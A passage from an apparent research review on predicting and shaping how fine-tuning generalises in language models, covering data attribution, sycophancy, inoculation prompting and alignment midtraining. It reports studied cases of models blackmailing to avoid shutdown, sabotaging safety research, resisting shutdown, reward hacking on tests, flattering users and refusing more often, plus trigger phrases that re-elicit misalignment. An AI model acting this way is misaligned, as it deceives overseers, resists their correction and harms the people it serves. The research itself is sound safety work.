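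Forecasts based on one per cent of the examples were much the same as those based on the full dataset. Forecasting therefore takes little compute, and the relevant signal must be spread widely through the data. But if the forecast from the full dataset is wrong, a matching forecast from a small sample will be wrong too.

### One dimension that looks like many

Refusals may explain much of the positive correlations. In the test of values, the response that best expressed a value was often a refusal. Respect for intellectual property, for example, might mean declining to reproduce a book. The researchers gave each value a refusal score, the share of refusals among the example responses most favourable to that value. Across 12 leading models, these scores often correlated strongly with each model's ranking of the values, positively for Claude models and negatively for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok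 4.

A method that detected only whether a dataset encourages refusal could therefore get much of the ranking right. It would seem to forecast 265 values while forecasting only one tendency. But some of the forecasts beat the refusal scores, so they contained more than information about refusal. They also predicted whether refusal would rise or fall, which the scores alone cannot do.

To reduce the problem, the researchers rebuilt the test with questions that were unlikely to provoke refusals and example responses that contained none. The changes in values still correlated somewhat with the old refusal scores. Refusal seems to be part of a broader dimension of caution. The main directions among the value vectors included one from safe to unsafe and another from emotion to logic. Datasets of bad medical, financial and sports advice all pointed the same way along these directions. The result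 supports the hope that a few dimensions describe a lot of behaviour, but it also means that a good forecast for 265 values is weaker evidence than it would be if the values were independent.

### What an average leaves out

A dataset's average does not show how strongly its examples conflict. OLMo became safer when fine-tuned on only the safer half of a collection of real conversations than when fine-tuned on the whole collection. Training on just the half that opposed the overall trend produced weaker, less predictable changes.

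A dataset's effect also depends on the model's existing tendencies. Researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a version of OLMo's DPO data. This exactly reverses every difference between the responses, and so reverses any forecast based on those differences, but the actual effects were not equal and opposite. The swapped data made the model more inclined to refuse, and this change was larger and easier to predict than the change from the original data. SFT had already made the model fairly safe, and reinforcing that was apparently easier than undoing it.

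Averaging also assumes that the effects of different data add up, which is not always true. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that data with little effect alone can have a large effect when mixed with harmless data, so auditing each dataset separately can be misleading.

The researchers reasonably call their results on prediction "somewhat inconclusive". Their signal predicts changes in a model's values better than chance, but it doesn't predict how large those changes will be, and it may largely reflect one underlying factor.

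Bhalla and colleagues got more accurate forecasts on a narrower task. They used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of features that were more active in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones, and predicted that these features would become more active in the model's own responses after DPO. For features common across the dataset, the forecasts explained 90% of the variation in the changes. For features tied to a particular kind of prompt, they explained 58%, partly because many of those prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data.

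The 90% figure comes from a favourable test, since the researchers measured the changes with the same kind of features and on prompts from the training data. It is mostly evidence that the model learned what distinguished the preferred responses. The forecast that the model would comply more with unsafe requests is better evidence, because the researchers made it by inspecting the data and then confirmed it with separate safety tests. A specific warning like this is also more useful to developers than a ranking of 265 values, because it helps them decide which examples to read.

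### Why the most influential example is not an explanation

Data attribution works backwards from a trained model, estimating how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. One standard formula is

influence = −(∇φ)ᵀ **H**⁻¹ ∇ℓ.

Here ∇ℓ describes how the example's loss changes with the weights, and ∇φ describes how the behaviour changes with them. The matrix **H** measures how sharply the total loss curves in each direction, so **H**⁻¹ emphasises directions in which the weights can change without raising the loss much on the rest of the data.

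In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) checked such estimates by retraining. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on bad career advice, and the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Retraining without a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the fifth rated most influential lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the fifth rated least influential raised it to almost 55%. The estimates had identified real differences between examples that were all bad advice. They worked best on the model that had produced them, so a developer could not simply reuse them for another model.

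But most of the misalignment remained even without the most influential fifth of the training data. The method also needs a misaligned model, because it uses that model's answers to calculate ∇φ. A developer can therefore use it to repair a dataset for the next run, but only after a first run has produced a misaligned model.

A training example's high influence score does not by itself explain a model's behaviour. After DPO, OLMo sometimes validated the beliefs of a user who appeared to be psychotic. Researchers studying its values scored the training examples by their influence on this behaviour. The highest-scoring example favoured going along with a user's request over refusing it, while the lowest-scoring one favoured refusing, and the model had trained on both. Some example will score highest for any behaviour, so finding it does not explain why the opposing examples failed to prevent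 the behaviour, which a forecaster needs to know.

The rise in OLMo's sycophancy is even harder to attribute, because no small group of examples seems responsible. Blank and colleagues searched the roughly 260,000 DPO pairs and found only 11 in which a user corrected a fact, none of which showed the model wrongly giving in. Removing as many as 60,000 pairs flagged by an attribution method had only a weak effect.

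The models that wrote the responses were a much better guide. In nearly half of the pairs, the preferred response came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model is generally better, but it also gives in to objections 22.5 times as often. DPO trains a model on the contrast between the two responses, so it can teach the model to give in more often even when neither response is about the user being wrong.

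Blank and colleagues tested the idea by training 15 models with different pairs of teachers. If s_C is the sycophancy rate of the teacher that wrote the preferred responses and s_R is the rate of the other teacher, their predictor is

ln(s_C / s_R).

This measure is zero when the teachers are equally sycophantic and about 3.1 for the two Qwen models. It explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. Before training, the model gave in 12% of the time. Training on the original Qwen pairs raised this to 35%, while training with the preferred and rejected responses swapped lowered it to 0.6%.

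This forecast is practical because a developer can measure both teachers before training anything, without access to activations. But the 76% describes how well the line fits the runs used to draw it, so predictions for new pairs of teachers could be worse. As with the forecasts of subliminal learning, the developer also has to know which trait to look for.

### Injecting a dataset's average activation

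Another way to forecast is to imitate the effect of training without changing any weights. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, run each training example through the original model and record the activation at its last token, **h**ᵢ. While the model answers test questions, they add the average of these activations at every layer:

**a** ← **a** + α · (1/n) Σ **h**ᵢ.

The number α sets the strength. This resembles steering, but the vector is an average rather than a difference between two sets of text, so it includes everything the examples have in common.

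They tried the method on datasets built to pass on a hidden preference, from which they had removed any visible reference to the target. For Qwen3-14B, the percentages of answers that named each target were:

| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

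The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom are close. The forecast for Reagan has the right direction but misses most of a very large change, and the forecast for New York has the wrong direction. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also reduced the rate at which the model named New York to 0.8%. The drop for New York may therefore have come from fine-tuning itself, which the injection does not imitate.

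Even the successes are less impressive than they look, because Wang and colleagues tried values of α between 0 and 8 and reported the best result as the prediction. A developer who had not yet trained the model would not know which result was best. The prediction depends heavily on α. With an average taken from 32 of the Reagan examples, it was 18.8% at α = 1, 21.4% at α = 2 and 3.2% at α = 3, where the model's text starts to break down, and no setting in that test came near 98.4%.

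The forecasts of unsafe behaviour have a similar weakness. For a harmless dataset that included discussions of safety, adding the average at α = 2 raised the rate of unsafe answers from 40.75% to 47.25%, while actual training raised it to only 41.85%. Subtracting the average at the same strength also raised the rate, to 48%. Because adding and subtracting raised the rate by similar amounts, much of the effect probably comes from disturbing the model rather than from anything specific to the data.

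The method takes about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning, so it could still be useful as a rough warning. On a larger Qwen model, it predicted that the preference for pandas would reach 23.2%, but after training it was 63.4%, so a developer would have had some warning, but not of a change that large.

### Asking people and language models

A forecaster can also read the data. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, showed machine-learning researchers a selection of 64 datasets that looked fairly ordinary but had unexpected effects, and asked them to choose which of eight behaviours each one would cause. Random guessing would have been right half the time, because many datasets caused more than one of the behaviours. The researchers were right 63% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 86%.

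The gap between people and the model is real, but these scores measure insight poorly. About 67% of the datasets made a model more likely to resist being shut down, so someone who always gave that answer would have done slightly better than the researchers. When GPT-5.6 Sol missed the behaviour that a dataset was built to cause, it relied heavily on this answer. It identified the intended behaviour 57% of the time, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for chance.

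Unlike the survey about emergent misalignment, this study measured how often experts' predictions came true. But it can't show how well experts would predict the effects of typical training data, because an automated search produced these datasets partly to be hard to predict. The surprising effects also carried over to other models less often. Of the datasets that three automated forecasters all got wrong, 53% had the same effect on all five other models tested, compared with 84% of those the forecasters got right.

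Language models do much worse on the larger set of questions in *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026). It has more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a certain model on a certain dataset would significantly increase a failing such as deception or sycophancy. Leading models that simply read 100 examples and gave a probability had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Models that forecast how training would affect themselves scored 0.448. These models were weaker than the other forecasters, so their low score may reflect poor forecasting in general rather than poor self-knowledge.

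Their best system scored 0.801 on models and datasets it had not trained on. A language model searches the dataset and rates how consistently the data pushes towards the failing in question and how broadly it pushes towards bad behaviour. A logistic regression then combines these ratings with how common the failing is after fine-tuning in general and how often the model being fine-tuned showed it beforehand. The regression relies mostly on the rating for breadth, so, as with refusal in OLMo, a single general tendency accounts for most of the prediction.

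Chen and colleagues measured failings with multiple-choice questions and trained on only 1,000 examples at a time, many with deliberately planted flaws. When they used the system to filter a real dataset, the resulting models did better on the multiple-choice questions in most cases, but a longer behavioural audit found no clear benefit. They could not test the method of Wang and colleagues on closed models, whose activations are not public. As the nearest substitute, they used the model's rate of bad answers before training, which scored 0.410 by itself. This is a weak comparison because that rate does not take the dataset into account.

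### Training a model to predict its own generalization

Models that are poor at predicting their own generalization might improve with training. Putting the training examples in a model's prompt is not enough to predict what fine-tuning will do, because emergent misalignment appears after fine-tuning on the examples but not when the model only reads them. In 2026, another group of researchers therefore trained models to predict the effects of fine-tuning more accurately.

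They began with 100 subjects of mildly bad advice, such as careers and finance. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on each subject and recorded its answers to questions about the others. They then trained the original model to give the same answers after seeing only a few of the copy's training examples in its prompt. For instance, after reading bad career advice, it should answer a question about savings as the copy trained on that advice would. They used half of the subjects for this training, which gave 2,500 pairings of a fine-tuning subject with a question subject, and kept the other half for testing.

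A Qwen model with 4 billion weights learned to predict how bad the answers would be on new subjects, more accurately than every simpler method the researchers tried. A version with half a billion weights did not. The successful predictions were fairly easy, though, because anyone who knows about emergent misalignment would guess that bad advice on one subject leads to bad advice on another.

The researchers then turned to trivial preferences and beliefs, where the connections should be less obvious. A 14-billion-parameter model did well, but many of the connections were still guessable, such as one between wanting to be an artist and coping with stress through creative activities.

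In one less obvious example, the prediction was far off. The researchers fine-tuned a model to use old German names for cities that are now Polish, such as Danzig. When asked which country suffers most from aggression and which is overly aggressive, the fine-tuned model answered "Poland" and "German", while the original model had answered Ukraine and Russia. The model trained to forecast such changes predicted Belgium and Montenegro.

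The researchers also wanted to test the method on effects that people would not foresee, like the nineteenth-century persona that came from training on old bird names. They could not run this test because they could not reproduce any of these effects in models of up to 14 billion weights. It is still unknown whether a model can learn to predict the generalizations that surprise people.

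## Choosing training material and framing to get the intended generalization

Developers who can't predict how a dataset will affect a model can still change the data, or the instructions around it, and see whether the model turns out better. Some of these changes have worked very well in tests, but it is less clear how many anyone could have predicted, or how many have effects that last through further training.

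### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds to the training examples an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves that instruction out when people use the model. Two groups published the idea under the same name in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics problems that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. The model then answered unrelated requests in capitalised Spanish too. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered unrelated requests in English, though still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

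The same technique works against emergent misalignment. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" sharply reduced broad misalignment from three datasets. One contained insecure code, and another contained reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly. The third only expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, but it too had misaligned the model without the instruction. The inoculated models still learned the narrow habits, such as writing insecure code.

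Tan and colleagues think that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. This could follow from the training objective, which pushes up the correct next token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the instruction raises a Spanish word's probability from 0.01 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.1. The instruction does not mention capitals, so they stay surprising and the model still learns them.

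Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, an instruction worded much like a successful one, but with no mention of errors in the code, did not prevent misalignment. In the second, the researchers taught a Qwen model that a character called Alice writes in capitals. An instruction that relied on this association worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned it. The explanation also fits the earlier finding that insecure code did not misalign a model when the users in the examples requested it for a class.

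### Choosing the instruction

The second group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), tested the method on small open models in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on programs that passed one visible test by hard-coding the answer. When the training prompts included an instruction to write code that works only on that test, the model learned to cheat less than it did without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, it solved more problems than before the fine-tuning, probably because it had still learned to follow instructions and write proper code. Asking for a general solution only at test time helped less, and irrelevant instructions, such as one not to use C#, did much worse.

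Wichers and colleagues predicted that the instructions that most strongly bring out the bad behaviour before training would work best. In four settings, the correlation between how strongly an instruction brought out the behaviour and how well it worked ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. This is one of the more practical forecasts available, because a developer can quickly test the instructions on the original model.

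It did not work for the Qwen model, which never cheated before training whichever instruction it received, probably because it was a base model and did not follow instructions. Inoculation still reduced its cheating. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation based on surprise, because the instructions can't have made the cheating much less surprising at the start. The model may have learned to follow them during fine-tuning.

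Small changes in wording also matter. In a test of flattery with a 2-billion-weight Gemma model, an instruction to behave as though the user's answer were right became much less effective when "respond" replaced "behave". Safety training can also make prompts less effective. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to bring out bad advice or broad misalignment, possibly because the original models refused. The researchers wrote ten new versions of one prompt and chose the best, which asked the model to play a villainous adviser.

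### Inoculation during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model can discover bad behaviour for itself, whereas in fine-tuning the developer supplies the bad examples. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which models first learned facts about reward hacks and then trained in production environments where they could use those hacks. The models learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work. Changing the instructions in the style of inoculation prompting reduced this spread. On the persona selection model, cheating is evidence of a dishonest character mainly when it is done without permission.

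In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test, rewarding a model with 120 billion weights only for giving dangerous advice. Without any protection, the model gave misaligned answers to nearly every question, including questions on other subjects. Inoculation prompting greatly reduced this on average, but in at least one run the misalignment spread anyway. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so a developer could not have known beforehand which one would fail.

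The right prompt can also still elicit the behaviour. Tan and colleagues elicited broad misalignment from their inoculated model with the prompt "You write insecure code", which they had not used in training and which does not ask for malice. They describe some of these results as mysterious.

### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

Inoculation limits the damage from bad examples. Training on good examples can also fail, because a model can copy the behaviour in them without extending it to new situations. Anthropic ran into this problem after finding that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to correct this in Claude Sonnet 4. In tests, the model took opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime 22%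 of the time on average.

They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant passing up very similar opportunities, but the rate only fell to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction, such as one to be open about uncertainty and respect society's rules, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant behaved just as well in both sets, but it discussed its values and explained its decision more often in the new set. Training on the best version of these transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%. They found similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with datasets of equal size.

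A third dataset, in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, was much less like the test. After training on 3 million tokens of this material, the model had a misalignment rate of about 1%, which matched the result from 85 million tokens of the improved transcripts. It also did better on a broad automated assessment of its behaviour. Training on situations like the test had hardly improved the results of that assessment, so a developer who looked only at the blackmail rate would have overestimated the progress.

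The comparison does not separate the effect of giving reasons from the effects of other qualities of a good response. The advice went through several drafts, and in the last step Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19%, although the earlier drafts were also advice about ethical dilemmas and presumably contained reasons too. The effect may depend on how good the reasons are, or on how consistent they are across the dataset.

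Kutasov and colleagues also report a counterpart to inoculation, in which placing an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved responses during training reduced misalignment further. If a request for bad behaviour makes bad examples less surprising, it should also make good examples more surprising and so strengthen their effect.

### Documents and stories

Training material can also give reasons in ordinary prose. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail. The researchers had expected the documents to help, partly because a model learns most of its facts from similar text. But they call several of their other results surprising and describe trying many versions of a dataset as one of the most important parts of the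 work.

To see whether the improvement would last, Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness to train versions of a smaller Claude model with and without this preparation. The prepared models kept their advantage. This result is encouraging, but the test was not severe, because the rewards favoured the same sort of conduct as the documents. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

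Stories can also teach a model things its developer never intended. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models to write stories about helpers with a distinctive trait, such as talking about bees, and then looked for the trait in ordinary conversation. After training on stories in which helpers turned harmful when insulted, the assistant also turned harmful when insulted. Developers therefore have to check everything the helpful characters do, as well as how the stories end.

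### Adding good examples or removing bad ones

A model reads a great deal about AI before anyone trains it as an assistant, including science fiction about machines that turn on people. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether this affects its behaviour by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They filtered discussion of AI out of the text for one model. For two others they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and acted either badly or well. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. These are the percentages of bad choices:

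| Pretraining text | Scenarios matched to the added documents | Scenarios with no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Documents on badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents on well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, even though the filter had flagged over 9% of the pretraining documents. This fits the word-embedding experiments, in which deleting the direct evidence for a pattern left most of the pattern in place. It also suggests that a model needs to learn what an AI should do in such a situation, which filtering can't teach.

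The advantage lasted through SFT and DPO. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on examples of well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also ended up better behaved than the ordinary one, which would not be expected under the original hypothesis. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct bad behaviour more easily when a model has a clear representation of it. They did not test reinforcement learning, and training on the good documents did not protect models from emergent misalignment.

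OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* did test it, on a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on 340 million tokens of the documents about good AI, another on the same amount about bad AI, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through reinforcement learning, with no safety training. On the original multiple-choice scenarios, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. On more realistic conversations, the two copies trained on the extra documents mostly behaved alike, and as well as or better than the third. On agentic tasks, all three had about the same average score. Training on documents about AI may have helped a little, but outside the original scenarios it hardly mattered whether the AI in them behaved well.

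### Does it matter when the model reads them?

Tice and colleagues also varied when the good documents appeared in training. After post-training, the model trained on them from the start chose badly 13.2% of the time. A model trained on about a tenth as many, all in the last 1% of training before post-training, chose badly 15.2% of the time. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit without repeating pretraining.

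Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, reached a different conclusion about values. They inserted short comments into about 10% of the pretraining documents. In these comments, an assistant reflects on the text in the first person and refers to a written constitution. One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another on the same comments only at the end. Both models had 3 billion weights and then went through the same fine-tuning.

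The early model chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the late one on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. The late model did no better on these than a model without comments. The early model also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the late one favoured learning and creativity. But the late model was at least as good at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into helping with harmful requests.

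A small trial would have shown little of this. When the model had 1.7 billion weights and was trained on a fifth as much text, the gap on the dilemmas was only about 4 points. The researchers changed the model's size and the amount of text together, so it is unclear which made early training more valuable.

Most of the early values' benefit on the dilemmas appeared only when the fine-tuning responses came from the same persona as the comments. To check that the values came from pretraining, Minder and colleagues removed every fine-tuning example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The early model still cited the missing articles 21% as often as it did after full fine-tuning, while a model trained without the comments never cited them. This is good evidence for the persona selection model, at least for a persona that researchers have deliberately introduced.

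Further training on chemistry lessons weakened every model's values, though the early models' values remained the strongest. Resistance to jailbreaks fell more. The success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the 60,000 chemistry examples mostly restored the values and brought the success rate back to about 2%. The researchers did not test whether the values survive reinforcement learning.

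Cho and colleagues (2026) take a different position in the title of their study, *Constitutional Midtraining: Content Presence Drives Alignment Gains*. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cho and colleagues found improvements in several settings, but weaker ones when a model had to resist pressure after fine-tuning.

These findings conflict less than they seem to because the studies measured different things. Tice and colleagues tested models on scenarios similar to the documents they had added, while Minder and colleagues' jailbreak tests measured refusals, which fine-tuning trains directly. In both cases, material introduced late in training was enough. Introducing it early had a clear advantage only for values and for dilemmas less similar to the training material. The evidence for that advantage comes mainly from a single set of 3-billion-weight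 models, so it is a reason to repeat the experiment on a larger model rather than to redesign pretraining.

### How 164 examples can outweigh 190 million tokens

Midtraining could also help when the later examples are ambiguous. In work on "model spec midtraining", Chloe Li and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on documents beforehand can influence what it learns from such examples. Baines and colleagues tested how robust this effect is in models with up to 110 billion weights.

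One experiment used an invented job in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. Some models read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter, and others read about dispatchers who maximize profit. Every model then trained on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the models usually acted on the one they had read about. The charter models followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit models chose profit 92% of the time.

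The researchers then replaced 164 of the assignments (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. After this change, the charter models followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit models chose profit 46% of the time. In conversation, the charter models still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before, so questioning them would not have revealed the change.

Bayes' rule, which the persona selection model uses in its strictest form, shows why a few examples can matter so much. Suppose a dispatcher who cares about profit is only 10% more likely to make each conflicting assignment than one who follows the charter. Together, the 164 conflicting assignments multiply the odds in favour of profit by 1.1¹⁶⁴, or about six million. The other 8,028 assignments fit both motives equally well, so they leave the odds unchanged. Real training moved the models much less,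 but the calculation explains why developers should worry more about a few clear contradictions than about a large amount of ambiguous data.

The documents also did little for rules that the later examples never demonstrated. When the later examples covered five of the charter's seven rules, the documents raised adherence to the other two from 19 to 53% in the largest model and from 26 to 37% in one with 27 billion weights. Part of that gain came from examples within the documents, and the gain shrank when the researchers replaced those examples with descriptions. In a second setting, an invented version of Python, adherence to undemonstrated rules fell during fine-tuning, which surprised the researchers.

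Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. In a 26-billion-parameter model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task. When the model reasoned before answering, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew.

### Rewarding good behaviour

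A little training on good behaviour might improve a model's behaviour broadly, since the effects of training on bad behaviour can spread. Jagadeesh and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tested this prediction with realistic conversations covering 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 fields. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with these conversations and compared the result with a model given the same amount of ordinary training. The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests not used in training, and its scores were 9.1 percentage points higher on average across all 53. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, but so were declines on three tests. Liu and colleagues also found that training good values can have side effects.

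Rewarding beneficial traits improved results on seven of the ten tests the researchers checked. When they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of the results improved significantly, so the gains came from the rewards rather than the conversations.

In another version, all the new conversations were about health. The model still improved on tests of deception and general misalignment outside medicine, and its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. This is nearly the reverse of the experiments in which bad medical advice misaligned a model.

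Part of the gain came from the new model refusing more often. The refusal rate rose from 13.2 to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5 to 2.7% in everyday conversations. But on questions that both models answered, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. The average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points, on the tests that used conversations from real users, so people may notice less improvement than the overall figure suggests.

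The results also do not mean that good behaviour is a single dimension. Before the training experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the scores of a range of OpenAI models on many alignment tests. The average correlation between two tests was about 0.11. One common factor explained 28% of the variation, more than the 15 to 21% expected by chance, but left most of it unexplained.

To see whether the improvement would last, the researchers fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice. Its score on a test of general misalignment fell by 0.08, while a comparison model's fell by 0.36. However, the comparison model had not gone through reinforcement learning, so the researchers acknowledge that the extra resistance could come from reinforcement learning in general.

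### Giving a trait its own place in the model

In all these methods, the training procedure determines where in the network a trait ends up. A developer might also try to control this by penalizing movement along an unwanted trait's direction, which reduced misalignment in a Qwen model that learned from another model's responses. Another approach is to tie the trait to a new token that the developer can later withhold.

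*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes a simple version. The model stores two lists of numbers for a new token, one for reading it and one for writing it, and both start as copies of the lists for the word "thing". The researchers train only these two lists until the token stands for the unwanted trait. They then use the token as the entire inoculation prompt during fine-tuning, and delete its lists before anyone uses the model so that no user can call up the trait by typing the token.

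O'Brien and colleagues gave their token its meaning by midtraining a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents. These described an AI that may misbehave in a special mode, named by the token, but behaves normally outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token. It gave misaligned answers to 21% of questions on the subjects of the training and 17% on a range of other tests. The rates were 49% and 41% for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but not trained on the documents or taught the token. The midtrained model still learned harmless habits from the fine-tuning data, such as answering in German.

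Ordinary inoculation prompting worked better than the new method on subjects covered in training and about as well on others. With settings chosen for the 120-billion-weight model, the new method did not work consistently at 30 billion weights and had mixed results at 550 billion. Increasing the documents from 300 million tokens to 1.8 billion made misalignment more common, perhaps because the model learned the examples of bad behaviour better than the condition attached to them. Even documents that linked the token to baking reduced misalignment somewhat, so part of the effect did not depend on what the token meant.

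Prompts that did not contain the token could also trigger the trait. Telling the model in ordinary words that it was in "quarantine mode" raised misaligned answers from 21% to 51% on the subjects covered in training and from 17% to 37% on other subjects. The words "sandbox" and "simulation" had smaller effects in the same direction. Deleting the token would not have prevented these increases.

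## Training that changes what a model says and leaves its representations in place

Training can limit when a trait appears without removing it, as it did in the model that misbehaved again when told it was in "quarantine mode". This can happen because a model's behaviour depends on both its internal representations and its readout, the way it turns those representations into an answer. Suppose training stops a model from flattering people. The model may no longer represent what the user wants to hear, or it may represent this as clearly as before but not use it in its answers. Both versions would pass the same tests. In the second, an unusual prompt or a little further training might bring the flattery back, so a developer who judges control only by behaviour could easily be overconfident.

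### Human or machine?

To separate the two, *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used a question with a known answer: whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The texts were short chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries in German. Laubrock tested six base models with 4 to 12 billion weights, along with their post-trained versions.

To measure what the models represented, Laubrock trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. To measure the readout, Laubrock asked each model the question and compared the probabilities it gave to "AI" and "human". Many models chose the same answer for almost every text, but the probabilities still varied from text to text. The score for both measures was

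d′ = √2 · z(AUROC),

where z converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. A d′ of 0 is equivalent to guessing. If d′ is 1, a random AI text gets a higher "AI" reading than a random human text 76% of the time, and if d′ is −1, it does so only 24% of the time.

The probes had a median d′ of 1.35 on the chat messages, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the textbook summaries. Classifiers that only counted words did about as well, so representing the difference required no special knowledge of authorship. But the models' own answers were often near chance, and some were clearly below it. For example, Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments after post-training.

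To get a negative score, the models must have linked some properties of the texts to the wrong kind of author, because a habit of answering "human" would shift the readings for all the texts equally. On the chat messages, most of the post-trained models treated long words and nouns as signs of AI, although the AI-written messages tended to be less formal than the human ones.

Post-training lowered d′ by an average of 0.34. For a model near chance, that is equivalent to going from ordering 60% of pairs correctly to ordering 50% correctly. The score fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons between a base model and its finished version. The average fall was similar across three wordings of the prompt, but the score fell with every wording in only eight of the 18 comparisons, so the result cannot be used to predict how post-training will affect a particular model.

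### Where the change is located

Laubrock then copied activations between a base model and its fine-tuned version while both processed the same prompt. In Apertus, copying the activations for the text made no difference halfway up the network. Copying the activations for the question and answer cue, which came after the text, lowered the base model's d′ from 0.43 to −0.42 and raised the fine-tuned model's from −0.04 to 0.41. At that depth, the two versions' representations of the text were interchangeable, but the versions used them differently.

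The separation was less clean in the first 12 layers of Apertus. When Laubrock copied the activations for the text from those layers into the base model, they accounted for between 22 and 46% of the difference. In OLMo 2, they accounted for none of it at any layer.

A second task shows how a probe can miss a change in representation. Laubrock asked the models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Supervised fine-tuning raised Apertus's d′ from −0.88 to the maximum of 4.54, and OLMo 2's from 0.80 to 3.36. Probes scored the maximum in both models both before and after post-training, so they gave no sign of a change beyond the readout.

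That conclusion would be largely wrong for OLMo 2. When Laubrock copied only the statement's activations at layer 12 from the fine-tuned model into the base model, the base model gained 82% of the improvement. Fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 represented negated statements, and the base model's upper layers could already use the new representation. A perfect probe score means that the information can be recovered from the activations, but training may still have changed its form.

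### The labels set the direction

Post-training made the answers about authorship worse and the answers about negation better. The training data may explain the difference. Laubrock searched OLMo 2's fine-tuning data and found 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. The search could have missed requests with unusual wording, so Laubrock also ran an experiment.

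The experiment fine-tuned several copies of the OLMo 2 7B base model on the same 20,000 conversations. Most copies also trained on about 2,000 short examples based on news articles. In one version, the examples gave the correct author, human or AI. In another, they followed a stereotype and gave "AI" for the more formal texts, which made half of the labels wrong. A third version used random labels, and a fourth asked an unrelated question about the subject of the article. These are the resulting values of d′, averaged over three runs for each version:

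| Model | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|
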